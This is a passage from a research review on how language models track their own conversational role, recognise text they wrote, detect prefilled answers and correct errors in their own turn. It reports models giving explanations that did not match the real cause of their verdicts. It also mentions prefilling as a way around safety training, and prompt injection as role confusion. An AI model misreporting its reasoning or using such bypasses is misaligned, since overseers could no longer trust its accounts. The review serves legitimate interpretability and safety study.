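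The chat template also affects other statements that models make about themselves. *As a Language Model* (2026) compared eight models with and without their chat templates and found that the template increased disclaimers and reduced talk of experiences. An answer of "you" is also such a statement, so it may depend on the template in ways unrelated to the index.

### Models with no self-index

Twelve models had neither a self-index nor recognition, but they may still have distinguished the roles. The standard requires assistant text to be further from user and system text than those are from each other. A model that represented all three roles clearly but kept them equally far apart would fail it.

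Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, found a direction for role in the internal states of Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on the same conversations from the user's and the assistant's points of view, then took the difference between its average internal states in the two cases. Adding this direction while the model wrote a request made the text shorter and more casual, like a real user's message, and subtracting it made the text longer and more formal. The two sets of reflections used different words, so the direction may capture each role's typical style as well as the role itself.

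A model can also keep track of speakers without a permanent mark for itself. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing fictional characters. They trained simple classifiers to read the characters' traits from the model's internal states. During each turn, the model stored characters that the current speaker had described earlier differently from other characters, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. It had no fixed slot for either speaker's characters. In another test, it made no difference whether the speakers were describing themselves or someone else.

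A model could use such a scheme to keep every speaker consistent, including the assistant. The finding is compatible with the self-index, because Bogdan and Lindsey examined how a model stores facts about characters, while Li and colleagues measured a difference in the model's internal states across the whole text. Li and colleagues did not test Qwen3-32B, so it might have both the scheme and the self-index.

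### Role without true authorship

The tested models had not written Li and colleagues' texts, so the self-index measures only role placement and cannot show whether a model detects who produced a message. The neutral texts also avoid a conflict that arises in practice, when text has the style of one role and the tag of another. The model's internal states may then follow the style, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* using classifiers trained on identical text in different roles.

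Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six models on words that the models had actually produced. On each trial, the user either supplied both words of a pair or left the model to make up the second. The model then had to say where the second word came from. When the question came within the same trial, the models identified all of their own words. When it came after a block of trials, they identified only 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's, where guessing would give 50%.

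In this task, the models could not tell who had supplied a word from the role tag alone, because they also had to repeat the user's words in assistant turns. They needed to check whether the user had written the word first. Without feedback on their answers, they identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, which suggests that they leaned towards attributing words to the user.

Researchers can also bypass the transcript and add one participant's internal memory directly to another's. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) tried this and asked the receiving model whether its memory now contained another participant's. A Qwen model answered yes in 96.1% of cases when the added memory was its partner's, 93.9% when it was a copy of its own, and 1.1% when no memory was added. The model's answers depended on whether the researchers had added a memory, and hardly at all on whose it was.

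## How models read text that they wrote themselves

Ranjan and colleagues asked models directly where a word had come from, and they often answered incorrectly. A model might still process its own writing differently, even if it can't report that it wrote it. G. and Lindsey looked for such a difference in the entropy of a model's predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token as it reads.

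### Lower entropy on a model's own answers

In a crossed test, five instruction-tuned models read their own and one another's answers to twenty open questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" The answers appeared in an assistant turn, in a user turn, and as plain text without a chat template.

Across model families and sizes, entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had written itself (on-policy) than on other text (off-policy). Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the gap does not come from one model writing text that is easy for all of them to predict. The gap grew with model size, and a base model had no gap.

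Base models also write tokens to which they assign high probability, so the base model's result shows that this alone does not cause the gap.

Post-training lowered entropy mainly on text in the assistant role, and lowered it further when the model had written that text itself. The effect was also stronger under the default Assistant persona than when a system message assigned the model another character.

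G. and Lindsey call this difference implicit recognition, but the term requires only that the model's predictions differ. A post-trained model could be more confident on its own answers because they resemble the replies it learned to produce, without representing anywhere that it wrote those answers.

The researchers compared training stages of OLMo-3, an open model, to find out when the gap arises. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the effect depended on the text being in the assistant turn. Preference training, which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, extended the effect to text outside the assistant turn.

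This order of events is hard to reconcile with the explanation that motivated the study. G. and Lindsey had argued that a base model only predicts other people's text, whereas a post-trained model produces its own responses and can benefit from recognising them. But supervised fine-tuning and this form of preference training both use replies collected in advance, so neither requires the model to respond to what it has just written. The researchers were surprised that these methods were enough to produce the effect. They suggest a possible feedback loop in which training makes a model more confident on assistant text, its replies then contain fewer surprising tokens, and this makes it more confident still.

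### What one surprising token does

That suggestion depends on a link between the surprise of one token and the entropy of the next prediction. G. and Lindsey measured this link in Llama-3.1-70B. They took a fixed context in which the model's prediction had entropy *H*, and added a single token with surprise *S*. They then measured the new entropy, *H*′, and repeated this with twenty tokens for each context, ranging from the likeliest to much less likely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

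Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

Here Δ*H* is the change in entropy, *H*′ − *H*. If a model draws tokens from its own prediction, their average surprise equals the entropy of that prediction. The difference *S* − *H* therefore measures how far a token's surprise exceeds this average. The coefficient *a* measures how strongly entropy changes with this excess surprise, and *β* is the change in entropy when the excess is zero.

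Suppose *H* is 1 nat, *a* is 0.2 (a value chosen for illustration), and *β* is zero. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 3 nats. Its relative excess surprise is (3 − 1)/1 = 2, so entropy rises by 40%, to 1.4 nats. A token with a probability of 60% has a surprise of about 0.5 nats, so entropy falls by about 10%.

The researchers fitted the line under three conditions: the instruct model at the start of a reply in chat format, the same model reading web text without a template, and the base model reading the same web text. *a* was similar in all three. The intercept *β* was near zero for web text in both models, but strongly negative in chat format. If *β* were −0.3 in the example, entropy would rise by only 10% after the unlikely token and fall by 40% after the likely one. A token exactly as surprising as expected would still reduce entropy by 30%.

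Post-training therefore left the reaction to surprise almost unchanged, but made entropy drift downward in chat format. Position may explain some of this drift, because all the chat measurements came from the first token of a reply, while the web measurements came from running text. The first word of a reply often determines what form the rest will take, which would reduce entropy even if the chat format itself had no effect.

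Under this mechanism, a model's own text lowers the model's entropy because the text contains few surprises. A sufficiently good imitation would do the same, since the equation has no term for who wrote the text.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether the model's internal representation of surprise causes the change. They grouped internal states by how surprising the latest token had been, then steered the model towards the average state of each group. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the model's predictions, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. The model also represented its own entropy, but steering across the whole range of that representation, from 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat format and 0.06 nats on web text.

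When the instruct model read web text, most of these representations lay in roughly the same directions as in the base model. When it processed its own reply in chat format, they lay in different directions, although most kept their internal arrangement. Post-training may have given the model a partly separate way of processing its own replies. But the text, format and author all differed between the two cases, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

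### How much of the effect is ordinary low surprise

A base model can also become more confident as it reads its own text, depending on the temperature at which the text was sampled. At a temperature of 1, where tokens are drawn in exact proportion to their probabilities, the entropy of base Llama-3.1-70B's predictions stayed roughly level as it wrote. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, so the text contains fewer surprises than the model's predictions imply. At these temperatures, entropy fell as the text grew longer.

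Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor of base and post-trained models. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy and gives the effective number of choices for each token. In both kinds of model, it usually fell as an answer grew longer. This happened even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

The base models in this study narrowed at a temperature of 1, but G. and Lindsey's did not, which may be due to a difference in sampling. At each step, Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

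To test what causes the decline in branching factor, Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with an equally long block of random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing. This happened in both base and post-trained models, so the decline does not depend on post-training. Random tokens are far stranger than another author's prose, so the experiment shows how a model reacts to unexpected text but not whether authorship matters. Testing that would require coherent text by a different author.

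Post-training typically divided the branching factor by between two and five, and near the start of an answer the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Yang and colleagues reproduced some of this drop in a base model, Llama-3-70B, by letting a smaller chat model supply a single word whenever the base model's predictions were uncertain. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor fell. Another model's words had made its predictions more certain, so a drop in entropy does not by itself show that a model has recognised its own writing.

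The effect of each training stage also varied between models. In story-writing tests with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42% and preference training reduced it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 15% and 26%. These figures measure confidence in general rather than the gap between a model's own text and other text, but they suggest that the OLMo-3 results may not hold for every model.

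G. and Lindsey attribute only part of the entropy gap to surprise and do not estimate how much. They suspect that a model also responds to its own style, the character of its default persona, and how well the text matches what it was going to write.

### A topic chosen before the first word

To study this last possibility, G. and Lindsey used eight pairs of requests. One request in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named it, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Both requests in a pair had the same number of tokens.

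The base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-70B generated fifty answers to each open request. In all eight domains, the instruct model covered fewer topics than the base model and wrote about its most common topic more often. Its topic was largely fixed before it wrote the first token, although nothing in the request favoured that topic.

The researchers then took the opening words of the model's answer to the specific request ("Haggis is") and used them to start its answer to each of the two requests. These words are off-policy after "Think of a food". In every domain, the instruct model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when the opening was off-policy. The same model had written the opening words in both cases, in the same style, so the difference must come from how well they fitted the request.

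The base model showed the opposite pattern, with lower entropy when the words followed the open request. G. and Lindsey suggest that the prefill narrowed a request that otherwise allowed many topics. The instruct model had already narrowed the topics, so the same prefill forced it to change topic.

### Comparing an answer with a stored intention

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could also report a prefill when asked. A system message told it that in half of the trials, researchers had written the beginning of its response. After answering the question, the model had to analyse its response and end with the verdict "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

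G. and Lindsey suspected that the verdict depended on comparing the answer with a topic stored in the model's internal states during the user's message. They tested this by changing the keys and values, two sets of numbers that a model saves for each token at every layer as it reads and uses when it processes later tokens. They replaced the keys and values for one request with those for the other request in the pair and left the visible text unchanged.

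| Visible request | Answer | Keys and values inserted | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think of a food" | The model's free choice, such as pizza | From "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| "Think of a food" | Begins with the prefill "Haggis is" | From "Describe haggis" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

In each of the eight domains, the first change produced a false alarm for at least one timing of the replacement. The researchers tried the second change in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the change, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth.

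The replacement worked even when the researchers made it between the model's answer and its analysis, so the states of the answer itself were unaltered. The model therefore appears to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict, by looking back at the user's message.

This is strong evidence that the verdict depends on the stored states, but weaker evidence that those states contain an intention. The states from "Describe haggis" also contain the request itself, so a model that checked only whether its answer suited the request would accept an answer about haggis after the replacement and find one about pizza suspicious. The unaltered trials are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good response to "Think of a food" and the model still flagged it. Even there, the abrupt opening "Haggis is" may have seemed out of place after an open request, since in a published example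 without a prefill, the model began by announcing the concept it had chosen.

The model's explanations did not mention any such comparison. In one example with a prefill, the model wrote that the first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". It may also have used style, but the patching results give reason to doubt that its explanation gave the main cause of its verdict.

G. and Lindsey next tested whether detection uses the same representations as the entropy effect. They divided the change caused by the replacement into two parts, one along the directions for entropy and surprise and the other containing everything else. The entropy and surprise part alone did not change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect. The representations a model uses to report a prefill can therefore differ from those that make it less certain after one. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues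 (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in the behaviour of newer models, where style mainly affected whether a model reported a prefill and its own preferences mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer.

### Making a forced word seem intended

Replacing the states of a whole request changes both what the user asked and what the model planned to say. Lindsey (2026) made a narrower change in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The user showed a Claude model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then the user asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually said it was an accident.

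Lindsey then repeated the test while adding a representation of "bread" to the model's internal states as it read the sentence. To get this representation, Lindsey recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state for a hundred other words. With the representation added, the model more often said that it had meant to give that answer, and it invented reasons why bread had come to mind.

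Lindsey tested fifty pairs of sentences and words, with two controls:

- Adding the representation of a different, random word showed whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The model had to hold a representation related to the prefilled word before it became much more likely to accept that word as intended.
- Adding the right representation later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, did not produce a similar effect. The representation had to be present before the prefilled answer.

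The second control is compatible with G. and Lindsey's late replacement, which did change the verdict, because the two interventions altered different states. G. and Lindsey altered the stored states of the original request, whereas Lindsey added the word to the states of the later question. Both results suggest that the model retrieves what it had represented before the answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect of the Claude models Lindsey tested, and many of the others showed a smaller one. Lindsey compared the models using the best layer and strength for each, so the results show what the method can achieve at best, not how often models consult earlier states in ordinary conversation. Lindsey also used only one wording of the question.

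A simpler possible explanation is that adding "bread" while the model reads a sentence makes the sentence itself seem related to bread. "Bread" would then be a sensible answer even if the model didn't use a plan. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, which tests whether the injection had overwritten the words but not whether it had changed their associations. Lindsey accepts that a model could use anything from the raw text to a fully formed intention. The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the layers of Opus 4.1, which suggests that the model used something more processed than the raw text.

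Lindsey proposes that attention heads compare the word in the answer with the word the model had been about to produce. This check would be useful to an assistant because people often use prefills to get around its safety training.

### The Assistant persona as the point of comparison

In these experiments, the model was playing the Assistant, the character that post-training gives it by default. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested whether the model judges authorship the same way when it plays another character. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of thirty news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries as each of these characters and as the ordinary Assistant, and said whether "Me" or "Someone else" had written each one.

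The characters claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78. Each character was more likely than any other to claim the summaries it had written. As the Assistant, the model readily claimed text by characters similar to itself. In a smaller test with ten characters, it claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05.

Entropy predicted the Assistant's claims well. For each character, G. measured the entropy of the Assistant and of the model playing that character as both read the character's summaries, then subtracted the character's entropy from the Assistant's. A large difference means that the text was much harder for the Assistant to predict than for the character that wrote it. Across the 22 characters, this difference had a correlation of −0.81 with the Assistant's claims. The distance between the model's internal states as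 the Assistant and as the character predicted the claims even better, with a correlation of −0.88.

One way to extend this to other characters is to compare the reader's entropy with the writer's. That worked for characters close to the Assistant, such as the professor, but failed for distinctive ones such as the pirate and the dragon. Their judgements of each other's summaries were also asymmetrical. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

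For distinctive characters, a comparison with the Assistant worked better:

Δ*H*ᴀ = *H*(Assistant reading the text) − *H*(character reading the text)

When playing the pirate, the model tended to claim it had written a text if it was more confident about the text than it would have been as the Assistant. The comparison did not include the actual writer's entropy.

G. checked whether any other character could replace the Assistant in this formula. Of 23 candidates, the Assistant was among the three best for seven of the eight most distinctive readers, so it is an unusually good reference for distinctive characters, though not necessarily the best. For readers similar to the Assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd, and the base model did not work well as a reference either. The formula predicted the claims of readers left out of the fitting only moderately well, with an average correlation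 of 0.47 between predicted and actual claims.

G. offers a speculative explanation. To judge whether it wrote a text, a model playing the pirate needs another author to compare itself with. The prompt doesn't describe a dragon, so the model has no direct access to how the dragon writes. But it can always return to the Assistant, because the prompt created the pirate by shifting the model away from that default. The experiments did not test this mechanism directly.

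In a related task, Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models were best at detecting concepts researchers had injected into their internal states when under an assistant persona. Macar reports in a summary of the work that base models lacked this ability and that it emerged with contrastive preference training. This resembles the OLMo-3 results, in which preference training extended the entropy effect beyond the assistant turn.

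Low surprise alone cannot explain how Llama judges authorship. It had very low entropy on memorised texts such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it almost never labelled them as its own. It could also identify famous authors from short passages, and G. found signs that it recognises them partly through the same mechanism it uses for its own text. If so, Llama may treat itself as another familiar author.

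G. steered the model's internal states along the main direction for entropy and could move the probability of "Me" from about 0.05 to 0.99. This seems to conflict with the finding that prefill detection does not use the directions for entropy and surprise, but the tasks differ. When a summary is pasted into a user's message, the model has no earlier intention to check, so it must judge from the text and its context. Steering also affected the model's own summaries and human-written ones alike. At full strength, it made the model claim or reject almost everything, so it changed how readily the model claimed a text without helping it tell the two kinds apart.

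## Correcting the same error in the model's own turn and in the user's

Users often ask a model to check its earlier work, though they rarely ask whether it wrote a text. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found no reliable evidence that models could correct their answers in general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting the same model. Models did better with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, or after large-scale training in correction.

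Such failures do not show whether a model lacked the knowledge to correct its error, so Tsui also presents the same error in a user's turn.

### Measuring the blind spot

Tsui used three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems with worked solutions, and GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each solution. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder maths problems with solutions that contain a language model's genuine mistakes.

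Fourteen open models that do not reason before answering received each error in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether they reached the correct final answer. The self-correction blind spot is then:

Blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in the assistant's turn) / *P*(correct | error in the user's turn)

Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, reached the right answer on GSM8K-SC in 97.4% of cases when the error was in the user's turn and 65.5% when it was in its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%, meaning that it corrected about a third fewer errors in its own turn than in the user's.

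The fourteen open models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Over the three datasets, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 52.5% and Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4%. Four of the open models also took tests of logical deduction and of tracking objects as they change places, and their average blind spot on these was 62.8%.

The table shows how often the fourteen models reached the right answer. The last column gives the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the assistant's error.

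| Dataset | Error in the user's turn | Error in the assistant's turn | Assistant's error followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models differ widely from these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K-SC, but it corrected only 18.1% of the errors in the user's turn and 2.0% in its own. That 16-point gap is half the size of Sonnet 4's on GSM8K-SC.

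### Training on replies without mistakes

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data. People who write or choose model replies prefer polished ones, so the data seldom includes an assistant making a mistake and then fixing it. To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", in several public datasets. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained none, and the 95th-percentile example contained only one. In two large datasets of model reasoning, the medians were 30 and 170.

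The models' replies showed a similar imbalance. They contained more of these words when the error was the user's than when it was the model's own, by 179.5% on GSM8K-SC and 73.6% on PRM800K-SC.

Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that included errors and corrections, and the average blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on the maths datasets, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. Part of the drop occurred because the fine-tuned model became worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three datasets, which also lowers the ratio. But most of it came from the model getting better at correcting its own errors. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

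Under the training explanation, a model could continue its errors without favouring its own words, because it has learned from polished examples that an assistant's reply rarely contradicts itself halfway through.

### Why one added word helps

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. The error was still in the assistant's turn, so if the models had a bias toward keeping their own text, one word was enough to overcome it. General coherence pressure would easily explain the effect. In ordinary writing, a correction often follows "Wait", so once the word is in the context, correcting the error becomes the natural continuation.

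Reasoning models often produce such words unprompted, and Tsui found that their blind spots were small or negative. A negative blind spot means the model corrected more errors in its own turn than in the user's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, had a blind spot of −3% on GSM8K-SC and −5% on PRM800K-SC.

Users can switch the Qwen3 models' reasoning on and off, which allows the same model to be compared in both modes. With errors in its own turn and reasoning off, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% correct across the datasets. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. The parameters were the same throughout, so the model was able to correct these errors even when it did not.

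A model with a small blind spot may still recover poorly from bad text. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful passages into the thinking of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. Some passages rambled, some solved an unrelated or slightly altered problem, and some solved the right problem incorrectly. When asked about the passages separately, the models could usually identify them as unhelpful, except for the incorrect solutions, which they struggled to identify. When the same passages appeared in their own thinking, the models often continued from them, and their accuracy dropped.

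Larger models were no better than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages, and were sometimes worse. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably after incorrect solutions, but accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved when they started from scratch. This is compatible with Tsui's results, because a blind spot near zero means only that a model corrects errors about equally often in its own turn and in the user's, so it may still correct few in either.

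### A direction for conversational role

To look for a mechanism, Tsui compared the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of each error. The average difference between the two placements is what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction:

*d* = average of [*h*(error in the assistant's turn) − *h*(error in the user's turn)]

Subtracting *d* should make the model treat an error in its own turn more like a user's error. Tsui calculated *d* from GSM8K-SC alone, then subtracted it at layer 13 while the models processed errors from all three datasets. The two controls were the opposite direction and a random direction of the same length. The table gives the share of correct answers when Tsui subtracted three times the direction.

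| Model and dataset | No steering | Role direction | Opposite direction | Random direction | Error in the user's turn, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCLI5 | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 25.8% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 13.4% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, SCLI5 | 55.9% | 63.3% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 19.0% | 31.4% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
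| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 14.1% | 20.5% | 10.0% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

On the two maths datasets, steering along the role direction increased correction and the controls did not, but much of the gap remained, particularly in Qwen. Results on the trivial questions were less clear, because steering in a random direction stopped Llama from correcting anything, and Qwen's blind spot was too small to show a difference between the role direction and the controls.

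"Wait" barely moved the models' states along this direction. Measured in the same units as steering strength, the average shift was −0.09 in Llama and −0.01 in Qwen, compared with the steering strength of −3 in the table. The word must therefore work mainly in another way, probably through the association between "Wait" and a change of mind that models learn in pretraining. Tsui measured the shift only at layer 13, so "Wait" might still affect how the model represents role in other layers.

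It is unclear from the direction what the model is tracking. Unlike the self-index, the direction comes from only two roles, so it may mark any change of speaker. It may also mark whether a message has just ended. At a strength of −5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker for a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as though it were replying to someone else's message.

### A mathematical account of growing errors

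Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If *h*ₜ is the state at step *t*, the matrix *J*ₜ = ∂*h*ₜ/∂*h*ₜ₋₁ describes how a small change at one step affects the next. Multiplying these matrices over all the steps gives an operator, *F*, that maps an early disturbance to its effect at the end of the text.

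The spectral radius of *F*, written *ρ*, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If *ρ* is below 1, applying *F* repeatedly shrinks every disturbance towards zero; otherwise, some disturbances persist or grow. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when *ρ* is at least 1.

They estimated *ρ* at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B and 1.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, and reported blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. For two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and QwQ-32B, they estimated 0.81 and 0.74, and reported blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. The predicted and measured rates typically differed by 3.2%.

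The theory does not fit the experiment it is meant to explain. The proof assumes that a user's error enters as a token and a model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state. In Tsui's design, the experimenter inserted both errors as tokens, so this assumption cannot explain why the model treats them differently.

The explanation of "Wait" has a similar problem. In the theory, a word triggers correction if the relative size of its effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*). For Llama-3-8B, this threshold is about −0.13, which any word would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu accept that the threshold is meaningless when *ρ* is 1 or more, but their theorem predicts a blind spot only in models with such a *ρ*. They illustrate the effect of "Wait" with a *ρ* of 0.95, at which the theorem predicts no blind spot to correct.

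Petrova and Vejsiu also report a figure that is hard to explain. They give 64.5% as the average blind spot of their four models without any intervention, but the four rates they report average about 36%, and 64.5% is Tsui's average for fourteen models. For now, the theory adds little to the evidence on why role matters.

### Starting a new turn in every condition

In Tsui's experiment, the model continues its own message in one condition and answers the user's in the other, so role may matter less than whether the model starts a new reply. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They took a model's solution to a problem and added a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", as a further thought in the model's own turn. Every version ended with the same request to check the reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result, so the model always started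 a new turn.

In the baseline, the wrong claim appeared only in the model's thought. In the other versions, a copy also appeared in a user message, a calculator tool's result, or a system message labeled "memory". Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems each. In the ten combinations with a significant effect, adding the copy raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

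The rates look very different if one counts correct final answers instead. These are the results for two of the models on maths problems:

| Where the second copy appeared | Qwen2.5-72B named the error | Qwen2.5-72B final answer correct | Llama-3.3-70B named the error | Llama-3.3-70B final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| User message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
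| Tool result | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| System message labelled "memory" | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant, though 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Even when the error was only in their own turn, the models usually worked out the right answer but didn't mention the error. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can check its own thoughts but has not learned to treat a thought as a separate claim that it can name and reject. Warning Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors did not help. With the warning, it named the error in only 3.3% of cases.

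This makes turn position a plausible cause of part of the gap Tsui found in final answers. However, the two experiments are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues explicitly asked for an audit and inserted the wrong claim after the model had reasoned through the problem without it, which gave the model better material to work from.

Repeating the claim might draw attention to it whatever role the copy appears in. To test this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in another of the model's own thoughts. Qwen2.5-72B then named the error in 23.3% of cases, compared with 70.0% for the "memory" version.

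Another control casts doubt on whether the role caused this difference. When the researchers kept the system role but replaced the label "memory" with the nonsense word "xqzy", the rate fell to 30.0%. Brackets and other markings with no role tag produced rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. In this model, the system role by itself added nothing to the effect of setting the claim apart, and the word "memory" accounted for most of the effect. The researchers did not run this control on Llama-3.3-70B, where a plain user message had a much larger effect than on Qwen.

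A reversed version of the experiment gives better evidence that placement can affect the answer itself. Chen and colleagues inserted wrong claims into problems that the models had solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim in 83.3% of maths problems when it appeared as the model's own thought. When the claim came from a user, a tool or the "memory" message, no model adopted it in more than 3.3% of cases in any test. But when the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the model adopted the claim in 70% of cases.

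### Mistakes the models really made

The experimenters wrote most of the errors in these tests, and these may be easier for a model to spot than its own errors. Tsui therefore also collected mathematical and factual mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's turn. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes, depending on the model and dataset. On GSM8K-SC, two of these models had corrected 65.2% and 89.5% of the inserted errors when they appeared in a user's turn.

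Moving a natural error to the user's turn therefore seldom helped these models. Some of the problems may have been too hard for them, but the rate was only 10.5% to 12.5% even without one collection's two sets of olympiad-level problems. Larger models might catch more of their own errors.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch, but it is not a lower bound on the effect of whose turn contains the mistake. The test included only mistakes that the model had failed to correct the first time, so its success rate in its own turn was necessarily zero. A second attempt will sometimes succeed by chance, whichever turn contains the mistake. Measuring the effect of role would also require leaving the mistake in the assistant's turn and asking the model to check it.

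The results with inserted errors, like those from Li and colleagues' number-guessing game, are evidence against the simplest version of general coherence pressure. They are much weaker evidence for self-directed consistency, since a model might only have learned that assistants rarely interrupt themselves. The predictions of these two explanations differ more clearly when a user invites the model to revise its work in a new turn. A model that favours its own text should still be lenient towards its errors or resist changes.

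### Reviewing work in a new session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the common advice to have a model review its work in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them three times under each of four conditions. Song scored the reviews by precision (the share of reported problems that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors found), and F1, which combines the two.

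| Type of review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the original request | The request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

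The new session significantly outperformed only the second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004). Its advantage over a single review in the same session was not significant (*p* = 0.26), and the single review found slightly more of the planted errors. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant advantage over the single review. Song withdrew that claim after excluding one run of the same-session review, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files and could not be confirmed as the model's own output.

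Even a clear advantage would not have shown that authorship matters, because a new session also removes the earlier conversation and shortens the context. Language was another difference, since reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in new sessions were in English, while the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. The weak result for second reviews might be due to the influence of the first review, which was still in the model's context, but Song did not analyse what the second reviews added.

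### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

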